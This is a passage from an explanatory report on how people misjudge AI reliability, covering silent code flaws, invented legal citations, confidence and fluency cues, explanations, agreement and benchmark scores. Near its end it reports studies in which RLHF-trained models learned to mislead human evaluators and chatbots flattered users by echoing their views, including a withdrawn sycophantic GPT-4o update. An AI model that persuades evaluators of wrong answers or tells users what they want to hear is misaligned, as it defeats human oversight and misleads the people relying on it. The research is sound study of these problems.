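Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the silent flaw. In the first round of three tasks, the average rating was 4.12 when they missed the flaw and 4.30 when they fixed it. In one task, the agent's code for merging overlapping classes also merged classes that were back to back. Only 1 of 12 participants fixed this, yet average confidence was 4.08.

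Few of the missed flaws came from a complete failure to check. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required checks, but their extra work was often of little use. In 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose this mistake, but testing a canceled charge would not. Participants produced evidence that revealed the flaw in 35 tasks, but in 5 of these they failed to see what it meant.

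Unlike in the checking model, extra time did not always help, because participants could spend it on tests that could not find the flaw. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it, but part of the difference must be repair time. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent flaws, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

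Participants rated themselves as more thorough than usual on tasks where they caught the flaw. They seem to have had some sense of how much they had checked, but not of whether they had checked enough.

### How people react to a failure they can see

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful with the next task. When a task with a silent flaw came right after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 flaws (50 percent). When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9 percent). The researchers suggest that the failure prompted people to look more closely and that a single correct result was enough to undo this effect.

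The loss of this extra care doesn't fully explain a rate as low as 9 percent. Participants fixed 39 percent of the silent flaws that came before the visible failure, so if they had only lost the extra care, the rate should have returned to about 39 percent. The correct result may have made them less careful than they were at the start, but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others. The difference between 50 and 9 percent remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they still call the result suggestive.

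Learning about silent flaws may have had a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent flaws they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. They aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better, but they did not check more often and their confidence hardly changed. Practice could also explain some of the improvement.

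To judge whether people overreact or underreact to a failure, it helps to know how much one failure should change a person's estimate. Suppose a user starts with no idea of the error rate and treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The best estimate after any number of uses is then

(errors seen + 1) / (uses + 2)

After 100 good results, this gives an estimated error rate of 1.0 percent. An error on the next use raises the estimate to 1.94 percent, which in the checking model is enough to make about three minutes of checking per draft worthwhile, where none was before. One further good result lowers the estimate only to 1.92 percent, and it takes about 100 more to bring it back to 1 percent. A user who relaxes after a single correct result is therefore forgetting the failure far too quickly, while one who gives up a useful system because of a single error is giving that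 error too much weight.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this second mistake algorithm aversion in 2015. They asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants chose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, which in some experiments were their own. Those who had seen how the model's forecasts turned out were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

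Later work narrowed the finding. In a 2017 experiment, Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol found that after bad advice, people cut their use of automated advice more than their use of human advice, but they did not find a general preference for human advice. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Their participants mostly had no chance to see the algorithm err, so the results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. People may begin with high expectations of an algorithm and lower them quickly when they see it fail.

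The forecasting experiments also differ from ordinary use of a fairly reliable AI system. Almost every forecast misses by some amount, so participants saw plenty of errors, and they had to accept or reject the model as a whole. In a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were much more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Checking an AI system's drafts is more like adjusting forecasts than rejecting the model, so a user who sees a failure can become more careful without giving up the system.

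Explaining why a system failed can restore people's trust in it. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found that people distrusted even reliable automated aids after seeing them make errors, unless someone had explained why the aids might err. The explanation led people to rely more on the aids even when this was unwarranted.

### Whether publicized failures restore checking

News reports could in principle make up for people's lack of personal experience with failures. Invented court citations are a good test case because they have been widely publicized and anyone can look up whether a cited case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how a federal judge in Manhattan penalized two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison expected the story to keep other lawyers from making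 the same mistake, but two years later he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

The main evidence is a database of court decisions in cases where a party relied on material invented by AI. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains it (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, ABA Journal, 2026). The database had 129 cases in mid-2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, 2025). By the end of December it had 712, about 90 percent of them decided that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). The total was 1,545 in early June 2026 (TinyApps, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). On October 10 it was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

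These totals imply that the database grew by about five cases a day both in the first five months of 2026 and in the four months after that. Publicity has clearly not put an end to invented citations. Whether it has made people check more is a different question, because the number of cases depends on five things multiplied together:

number of filings × share prepared with AI × share of those in which the AI invents something × share in which nobody catches it before filing × share in which a court notices and writes about it

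Only the fourth concerns checking. If four times as many filings used AI and the share that nobody checked properly fell by half, the count would double even though people had become much more careful.

AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Invented citations are probably also more likely to be caught, because judges and opposing lawyers who have read about them have more reason to look. Publicity could therefore raise the number caught even as it makes lawyers more careful. How often AI systems invent cases has presumably changed too, as newer models have replaced older ones.

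The database also leaves out an unknown number of failures. According to its description, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. It misses invented citations that nobody notices and those that a lawyer withdraws before the court writes a decision. Some entries may not belong there, since Charlotin marks the use of AI in some as "implied".

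The cases also include people whom the publicity was less likely to reach. Hicks notes that most involve people representing themselves, many of whom may never have heard of the 2023 case. A Stanford CIS analysis of American lawyers excludes these people, but according to the analysis, its sample is not comprehensive and went out of date almost immediately.

Experiments on decisions from experience suggest that any effect of publicity would be short-lived. A lawyer who reads a description of a rare event, such as a colleague's punishment, may at first take it very seriously. But each later filing that goes through without trouble adds personal experience suggesting that the risk is low. In the experiment by Roth and colleagues, most participants checked at first, but this was no longer true after three trials.

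Harsher penalties might not help much either. Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, simulated people who learn from the results of breaking a rule. They varied the chance of detection and raised the fine as that chance fell, to keep the average penalty the same. A policy of punishing all early violations stopped working when the chance of detection fell below about 30 percent, however large the fine. Unlike these simulated learners, a real lawyer can also read about other people's fines. But the result agrees with Evans's view that a likely $20 fine does more to slow drivers down than a remote risk of death.

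A better test of publicity's effect would compare random samples of filings from before and after a well-known case. Researchers could look up every citation and calculate the share that do not exist, separately for lawyers and people representing themselves. They would also need to know which filings used AI and how often the systems of the time invented cases. Even then, they would measure only the errors that are easiest to check. Hicks warns that AI can also produce arguments that quietly harm the client, and looking up citations would not reveal those.

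## How fluent and confident answers raise perceived accuracy

When failures are silent, users cannot see whether an answer is right, so they have to judge it mostly by how easily it reads, how long it is, how sure it sounds, whether it mentions sources, and whether it matches what they already thought. These cues affect the believed error rate, b, before users have checked anything.

A cue is useful only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. The rule for updating on it is:

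odds of an error after the cue = odds before × (share of wrong answers with the cue / share of right answers with the cue)

Suppose a colleague is wrong 10 percent of the time, and sounds certain in 90 percent of their right answers but only 30 percent of their wrong ones. When this colleague sounds certain, the chance of an error is 3.6 percent. Now suppose an AI system is also wrong 10 percent of the time, but sounds certain in 90 percent of its answers, whether right or wrong. When it sounds certain, the chance of an error is still 10 percent. A user who reads the system's confidence as they would the colleague's believes the chance of an error (b) is 3.6 percent when it is actually 10 percent (p). With the numbers from the earlier checking model, this user checks each confident draft for 6.4 minutes instead of 11.5, and errors escape in 2.8 percent of those drafts instead of 1 percent.

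People understandably take fluency as a sign of accuracy, because a person who does not know an answer often hesitates or says little. Fluency is weaker evidence of knowledge in a language model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that a model's false answers often have the same tone and fluency as its correct ones.

### Ease of reading and length

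How easy a statement is to read affects whether people believe it. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found in 1999 that people were more likely to judge a statement true when its color stood out from the background. Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2006 that readers judged authors who used needlessly long words to be less intelligent. Neither study involved AI, but language models write clear prose on almost any subject, so the same effect probably makes their wrong answers more believable.

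The evidence on length is more direct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some were multiple-choice questions, from school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. The rest were trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

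The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants could not see. For multiple-choice questions, that confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

They used two measures, calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If people give each answer in a set an 80 percent chance of being right and only 55 percent are right, the gap for that set is 25 percentage points. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

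| | Model's own confidence | People reading the usual explanation | People reading wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (percentage points)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 10 | 26 | 15 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 15 | 29 | 23 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% | 69% |
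| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 78% | 59% | 69% |

Given the models' usual explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities contained much more information about which answers were right. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at telling them apart than the others.

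People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and colleagues call the overestimate consistent, but it was much smaller for trivia, where people's calibration error was close to the model's. The choice of questions may also have exaggerated the overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the small GPT-4o model got 63 percent of the trivia right, compared with 85 percent in a broader sample. People who based their expectations on ordinary use would have overestimated accuracy on this set even if the explanations hadn't misled them.

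In a second experiment, the model's answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none, and were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with none. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

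Longer explanations therefore raised perceived reliability without changing actual reliability. In terms of the earlier table of noticed and unnoticed improvements, a longer explanation can lead people to imagine an improvement.

### Confident and doubtful wording

Confidence strongly affected ratings in the same experiment. People rated answers that began with "I am not sure" lowest and those that began with "I am sure" highest, whichever model had written them. Users therefore respond to expressions of doubt, but this helps them only if the doubt appears in answers that are more likely to be wrong.

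To estimate the effect of matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the two happened to match. Both calibration and discrimination improved, as the last column of the table shows. This was a simulation, so no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cutoffs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" using the same data on which they measured the improvement.

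Better-matched wording did not help people choose better answers either. After rating the model's answer to each multiple-choice question, participants chose their own, which matched the model's 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent. They could recognize a doubtful answer but did not know enough to correct it, though in ordinary use they could have looked it up.

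In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how well confident wording tracks accuracy in five languages. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language and asked them to express certainty or doubt in each answer. Native-level speakers rated how certain GPT-4o's expressions sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings rated the Llama models' expressions.

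The researchers then measured how people responded to such expressions. They recruited 45 speakers of each of three languages, all of whom also spoke English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
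| GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's confident answers that were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Confident openings that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |

In Mandarin, which the reliance study left out, 18 percent of GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong.

These models are no longer current, so their error rates matter less than how wording related to accuracy. On the English questions, GPT-4o was wrong about 19 percent of the time overall and 11 percent of the time when it sounded certain, so its confident wording was some indication of accuracy. The larger Llama model was wrong about 33 percent of the time overall and 36 percent of the time when it sounded certain, so a user would have done better to ignore its wording.

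Rathi and colleagues calculate overreliance risk by multiplying the share of confident answers that were wrong by the share of confident openings that people relied on. The risk was 7 percent for GPT-4o in English, 12 percent for GPT-4o in Japanese, and 55 percent for the smaller Llama model in Japanese. These figures combine error rates on exam questions with reliance on geography questions, and they assume that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. They also do not show that people relied on GPT-4o too much. Someone who accepts 66 percent of confident replies from a system that is right 89 percent of the time when it sounds confident may even be looking things up too often, depending on the stakes. Relying on the smaller Llama model that often would be a serious mistake. Participants could not adjust their reliance because they did not know which system they were dealing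 with or how accurate it was.

Doubtful wording also has different effects in different languages. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, and 59 percent of its expressions in that language were weak ones such as "I think". But the same bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, presumably because hedging in Japanese is often just polite.

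An answer can gain people's trust without claiming certainty. According to Rathi and colleagues, earlier research found that people rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", even more than on emphatic ones, and that models rarely express doubt unless prompted to. Ordinary answers may therefore seem more reliable than they are because they contain no warning.

### Explanations

An explanation might expose a mistake in the reasoning, or it might make a wrong answer look better supported. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, described earlier, explanations helped because following one was much easier than solving the maze. But many explanations of factual or technical answers are no easier to check than the answers themselves.

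A 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes, found that explanations generally made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Verifiable sources made them rely less on wrong answers, and so did inconsistencies within an answer, which people took as a sign of unreliability.

Palod and colleagues tested explanations on people who could follow the subject but probably could not solve the problems. High school graduates judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation. The table's figures for the share of wrong answers accepted are derived from the accuracy figures that the researchers report.

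| What participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this only weakly. The model's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2. They also say that these explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but in their data false trust was highest, at 47 percent, when people saw no explanation. Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgments, so most of the differences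 in the last column could be due to chance. The group that saw arguments on both sides did accept the fewest wrong answers, which would make sense if counterarguments help people see where to look for mistakes.

A larger study found a clearer increase in reliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

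Explanations did not change people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. People followed the AI's predictions more often when the predictions came with a neutral explanation than when they came alone. Reliance leveled off or fell with the most extreme explanations, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language suspicious. The researchers had expected it to keep rising as the explanations became more persuasive.

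Accuracy did not improve even though people followed predictions that were correct about 70 percent of the time. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at recognizing when not to follow it. Unlike most users, the study's participants got feedback after every decision, but the effect remained after 20 rounds.

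Having another AI system check the work may not avoid the problem. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged another model's forecasts of household electricity use. Written explanations raised the confidence the two models reported but did not make their judgments more accurate on any of five tasks. A control condition suggested that the presence of text caused the increase, regardless of its content. The models also seemed worse at spotting forecasts based on abnormal data when they were given explanations. These findings matter for developers who use one model to review another, though they are not evidence about people.

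### Citations and mentions of authority

An answer can mention "research" or "experts" without giving the user anything to check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, measured how often this happens in two collections of real chatbot conversations, most of them from 2023 to 2025. They looked at 368,644 cases in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it.

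Their software detected appeals to authority in 31.9 percent of these answers and a web address in only 1.33 percent. In a small manual check, about two thirds of the detected appeals were genuine. If that rate holds, about 21 percent of the answers appealed to authority, still 16 times the share that included a web address. The true ratio is probably lower, because the collections do not preserve every link that users saw. Web addresses appear in only 0.5 percent of the records for Perplexity, a search service built around citations.

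Biswas and Lin also classified how users replied. In 28.7 percent of cases, users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. Answers that mentioned authorities or contained links drew more of these replies, whereas they should have drawn fewer if citations made people less careful. This does not show that citations make people skeptical, because users who were already doubtful may have asked for the sources. The records also do not show whether anyone clicked a link or checked an answer elsewhere.

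When an answer expressed uncertainty, the odds that the user asked for evidence rather than accepting it were 10 percent higher, and the odds that they disputed it were 4 percent higher. These effects are far smaller than the laboratory results would suggest. Participants in an experiment have to rate every answer, whereas a chatbot user can notice a hedge, trust the answer less and carry on. The features of an answer predicted the user's reply only slightly better than chance, and less well than the topic and stage of the conversation did.

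Citations can mislead even when users look at them. Biswas and Lin review research that found citations sometimes increase trust even when the source gives the claim little support. As the lawyers who filed invented cases discovered, a user who sees a citation but does not open it knows only that the system produced one.

### Agreement with the user's own view

People also judge a system by whether it agrees with them. This is reasonable up to a point, because someone who is usually right when they feel sure can estimate a system's accuracy from how often it agrees with them in those cases.

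*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) describes three experiments in which participants read profiles of people at real speed-dating events and predicted whether each person would want to see their date again. Participants then saw a model's prediction and made a final one of their own.

In the first experiment, 301 people began with 20 cases on which earlier participants had felt confident. The researchers set the model's predictions to match the majority's view in 40, 70 or 100 percent of these cases. Participants never learned whether any prediction was right. Everyone then saw the same model predictions for 10 cases that people tend to feel unsure about.

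In these uncertain cases, when people's first prediction differed from the model's, the group that had seen the model agree with them most often switched to its answer more often than the group that had seen it agree least often, by about half a standard deviation. The group with the most agreement also thought the model was more accurate, although it was right in exactly 70 percent of the first 20 cases in every group.

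To keep accuracy the same across models, the researchers had to vary which cases each model got wrong. The majority was confidently wrong in 6 of the first 20 cases. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same 6 mistakes. The model that agreed only 40 percent of the time got all 6 right, but made 6 mistakes in cases where most people were right. People trusted this model least, although it was the one that could have corrected their errors and whose own errors they were best placed to catch.

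The main danger of using agreement as a cue is that a system that shares its user's mistakes seems more accurate than it is, and the user is least likely to find those mistakes when checking. If a user misunderstands a tax rule in the same way as the system, reading the draft for longer will not help. In the checking model, k is close to zero for such errors, even if the user is good at finding others.

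In the second experiment, 466 new participants learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right in either 50 or 80 percent of them. Those who saw the higher figure relied on the model more, and how often participants had agreed with it earlier no longer had a clear effect. In the 80 percent group, people who had agreed with the model more often seemed to rely on it slightly less, though this could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who learn that a model they disagreed with was usually right may begin to doubt their own judgment. An overall accuracy figure can therefore lead people to stop judging a model by how often it agrees with them, which helps only if the figure applies to their own work.

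The third experiment again gave no accuracy information, and varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. People relied on the model less after disagreeing with it when they felt sure, but only if they had also felt sure when they agreed with it. If they had felt unsure when they agreed, confident disagreements made no clear difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel unsure of a subject may not be alarmed enough when a system contradicts something they do know. This result is less secure than the others because the researchers dropped about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable in how often they agreed with the model, which partly undoes the random assignment.

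In another experiment, how often an algorithm agreed with people made almost no difference to how often they later followed it. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. Across 10 difficult cases, the algorithm agreed with the participant's first prediction once, five times or nine times. More agreement did make participants more confident when they received no feedback.

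The two findings may be compatible. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement in cases where people felt unsure, and agreement in those cases is weak evidence of accuracy. They also told participants that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated and showed those probabilities with each prediction. Participants therefore had some information about the algorithm's performance, and such information weakened the effect of agreement in Lu and Yin's second experiment.

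### How training on approval can reward persuasive errors

People's reactions to these cues also affect how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer they prefer. When raters cannot tell whether an answer is right, they judge by the same cues as everyone else, so training rewards answers that seem right.

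Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models' explanations sound more confident than their internal probabilities warrant, since people tend to prefer long and detailed explanations. They also suggest an explanation that does not involve human approval, which is that once a model has given an answer, the most probable next text is text that supports it. Their experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

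In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used human feedback to train models on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They then gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone, but training made them better at convincing people and no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. Some of the wrong programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that people wrote for them.

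In the checking model, p stayed about the same while b and k both fell. Users would check less because the answers looked better, and they would find fewer errors per minute of checking. An ordinary improvement in accuracy at least leaves fewer errors to find.

Training on human approval can also make agreement a misleading sign of accuracy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that several chatbots tended to adjust their answers to fit the views a user had expressed. Human raters, and models trained to predict their ratings, sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a correct one. If a chatbot bases its answer on the user's view, its agreement is not evidence that the view is correct.

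The problem later appeared in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The company said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that had kept such behavior in check. The users who gave those ratings often couldn't tell whether an answer they liked was right.

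## How benchmark scores and accuracy claims set expectations

People often have an idea of how accurate an AI system is before they use it. The idea may come from a test score, an advertisement, a colleague's recommendation or the product's name. A published accuracy figure should be a better guide than the tone of an answer, because somebody has counted the errors. But the count covers particular tasks under particular conditions, which may be quite different from the user's own work.

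### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. If a model scores 95 percent, it got 5 percent of those tasks wrong. A user who expects the same error rate in their own work assumes that their tasks are about as hard as the benchmark's, that they use the model the way the researchers did, and that the model does about equally well on every kind of task in the benchmark.

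Test designers often choose tasks for their difficulty. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, they tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). This guaranteed low scores when the test came out in early 2025, and those scores were little evidence of how often the same models failed at ordinary work.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse. Its 544 questions involve tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. But they are not typical of easy tasks either, because the researchers built them from examples that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and kept only those where a failure would look absurd. Models probably fail less often on easy tasks in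 general than on these questions.

The results depend heavily on how the researchers count success. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 86 percent. Twelve of the models scored at least 98.5 percent under the most lenient rule, which requires only one success, and between 19 and 92 percent under the strict one.

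Much of the drop from about 97 to 86 percent comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, would manage that only 89 percent of the time. Users who decide separately how closely to check each answer need the single-try error rate, while those who try a system on one task and then trust it with similar ones need to know how consistent it is.

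Developers can also raise a model's score by letting it reason for longer, giving it tools such as web search, or entering a special version. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Meta released a different version, which later ranked far lower. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the launch. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have overstated their quality because it would have been partly due to luck.

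An average score can hide uneven performance across tasks, and models with similar averages can differ considerably in what they are good at. In Humanity's First Exam, 73 percent of the wrong answers came from questions about what is in an image, so a user who works only with text would see a different error rate from one who works with photographs. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6-Astra was best or joint best at 14 of them, and at least one other model beat it at each of the other seven.

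Suppose a model is right 99 percent of the time on nine tenths of a benchmark and 59 percent of the time on the rest. Its score is 95 percent. A user who relies on this score, but whose work resembles the difficult tenth, will think the error rate is 5 percent when it is 41 percent. With the numbers from the earlier checking model, this user checks each draft for 8 minutes instead of almost 19, and misses errors in about 8 percent of drafts instead of 1 percent.

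A score also counts visible and silent failures alike. If developers mainly eliminate the visible ones, the score rises while the number of silent failures stays the same. Users may then relax their precautions because the system makes fewer of the errors they would have caught anyway.

### Stated accuracy and experience

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) examines how people use a published accuracy figure once they have some experience of their own with the model. In the first experiment, 1,994 people made 40 predictions about speed dates and could revise each one after seeing the model's prediction, as in Lu and Yin's later experiments. The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and others that it had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of the time on a large earlier data set.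 All participants saw the same model predictions.

The claims were true, since the researchers had built four models with these accuracies. They picked 40 cases on which all four models agreed. After the first 20 cases, they told participants their own accuracy on those cases and the model's, which was 80 percent.

Before this feedback, people followed the model somewhat more often if they had heard that it was 90 or 95 percent accurate. Claims of 60 or 70 percent had about the same effect as no claim. According to a summary in He, Buijsman and Gadiraju's *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (2023), people's final answers matched the model's about 80 percent of the time when they had heard one of the two high figures, and about 75 percent of the time when they knew nothing about its accuracy.

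The stated accuracy still mattered after the feedback, but less. It accounted for 6.1 percent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer in the first half and 1.4 percent in the second.

It was reasonable to keep some faith in the claim, because 20 cases is a small sample. A model with 90 percent accuracy would get 16 or fewer of 20 random cases right about 13 percent of the time, so a result of 80 percent does not refute the claim. If the model got only 11 right, the claim would be very hard to believe, because a model with 90 percent accuracy would get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 times.

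In a second experiment by Yin and colleagues, 757 people heard either that the model was 60 percent accurate or that it was 90 percent accurate. They then saw it get either 55 percent or all of the first 20 cases right. After the 55 percent record, the claim no longer had a clear effect on how often people followed the model. But people who had been told 60 percent still followed it less often than those told 90 percent when it got all 20 right. The group told 60 percent updated too slowly, because a model with that accuracy would get 20 out of 20 right only about once in 27,000 times.

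A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared different track records. People followed the model more often in the last 20 cases if it had done better in the first 20, whether they had heard that it was 50 or 90 percent accurate. The stated accuracy also affected how often they followed it, even after a poor record, perhaps because 50 and 90 percent are further apart than the figures in the second experiment. In an unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, people seemed to compare the model's record with their own and to trust it more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

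A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction had no detectable effect in the first experiment, but in the maze experiments described earlier, people who were paid more accepted fewer wrong answers. The bonus may have been too small. Participants also had little use for extra effort, since they could think harder about the profile but could not look anything up.

### What people believe and what they do

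In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave 1,224 people the same kind of task and showed them a confidence score for each prediction, which is the model's own estimate of the chance that it is right. To measure belief, they also asked participants to estimate this chance themselves after every case. They varied the model's confidence, its stated accuracy and its accuracy in the first 20 cases.

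The table gives the effects in the last 20 cases, after people had learned the model's record. Each number is the gap between two groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Difference between the groups | Belief that the model's predictions were right | How often people switched to its answer | Trust rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence scores instead of low ones | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
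| Stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Accuracy of 95% instead of 55% in the first 20 cases | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Confidence scores had the largest effect on people's beliefs but hardly changed their behavior, which was most affected by the model's record. A change in stated belief is therefore weak evidence of a change in reliance.

Rechkemmer and Yin offer two explanations. People may have copied the confidence score when they estimated the chance that a prediction was right, since both were numbers between 0 and 1. Or they may switch to the model's answer only once their belief passes some threshold, so many changes in belief don't affect whether they switch. The checking model has a similar threshold.

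People also discounted the claims heavily. In one comparison from the first 20 cases, raising the stated accuracy from 60 to 90 percent increased their average estimate of the chance that the model was right by only 2.7 percentage points. They may have doubted that the figure applied to the cases in front of them, which is a sensible doubt about any benchmark score.

Explaining an accuracy figure better does not seem to help people judge when to follow a system's advice. He and colleagues asked 281 people to decide on loan applications with advice from a system that was 75 percent accurate, and used analogies to explain that figure. Successful analogies slightly raised ratings of trust, but people did not become better at following the system when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. A second study, with 248 people, had the same result. The researchers suspect that people relied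 on the system too little because they overestimated their own ability, not because they misunderstood the percentage.

Relying more on the model was usually a good idea in the speed-dating experiments. In Rechkemmer and Yin's last 20 cases, people's own first predictions were right 63 percent of the time and the model's 80 percent, so an exaggerated accuracy claim would probably have improved people's final predictions. Checking an AI system's draft is different, because the user can find errors that both they and the system would have made in a first draft. An exaggerated claim then makes the user miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

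### The same chatbot with different descriptions

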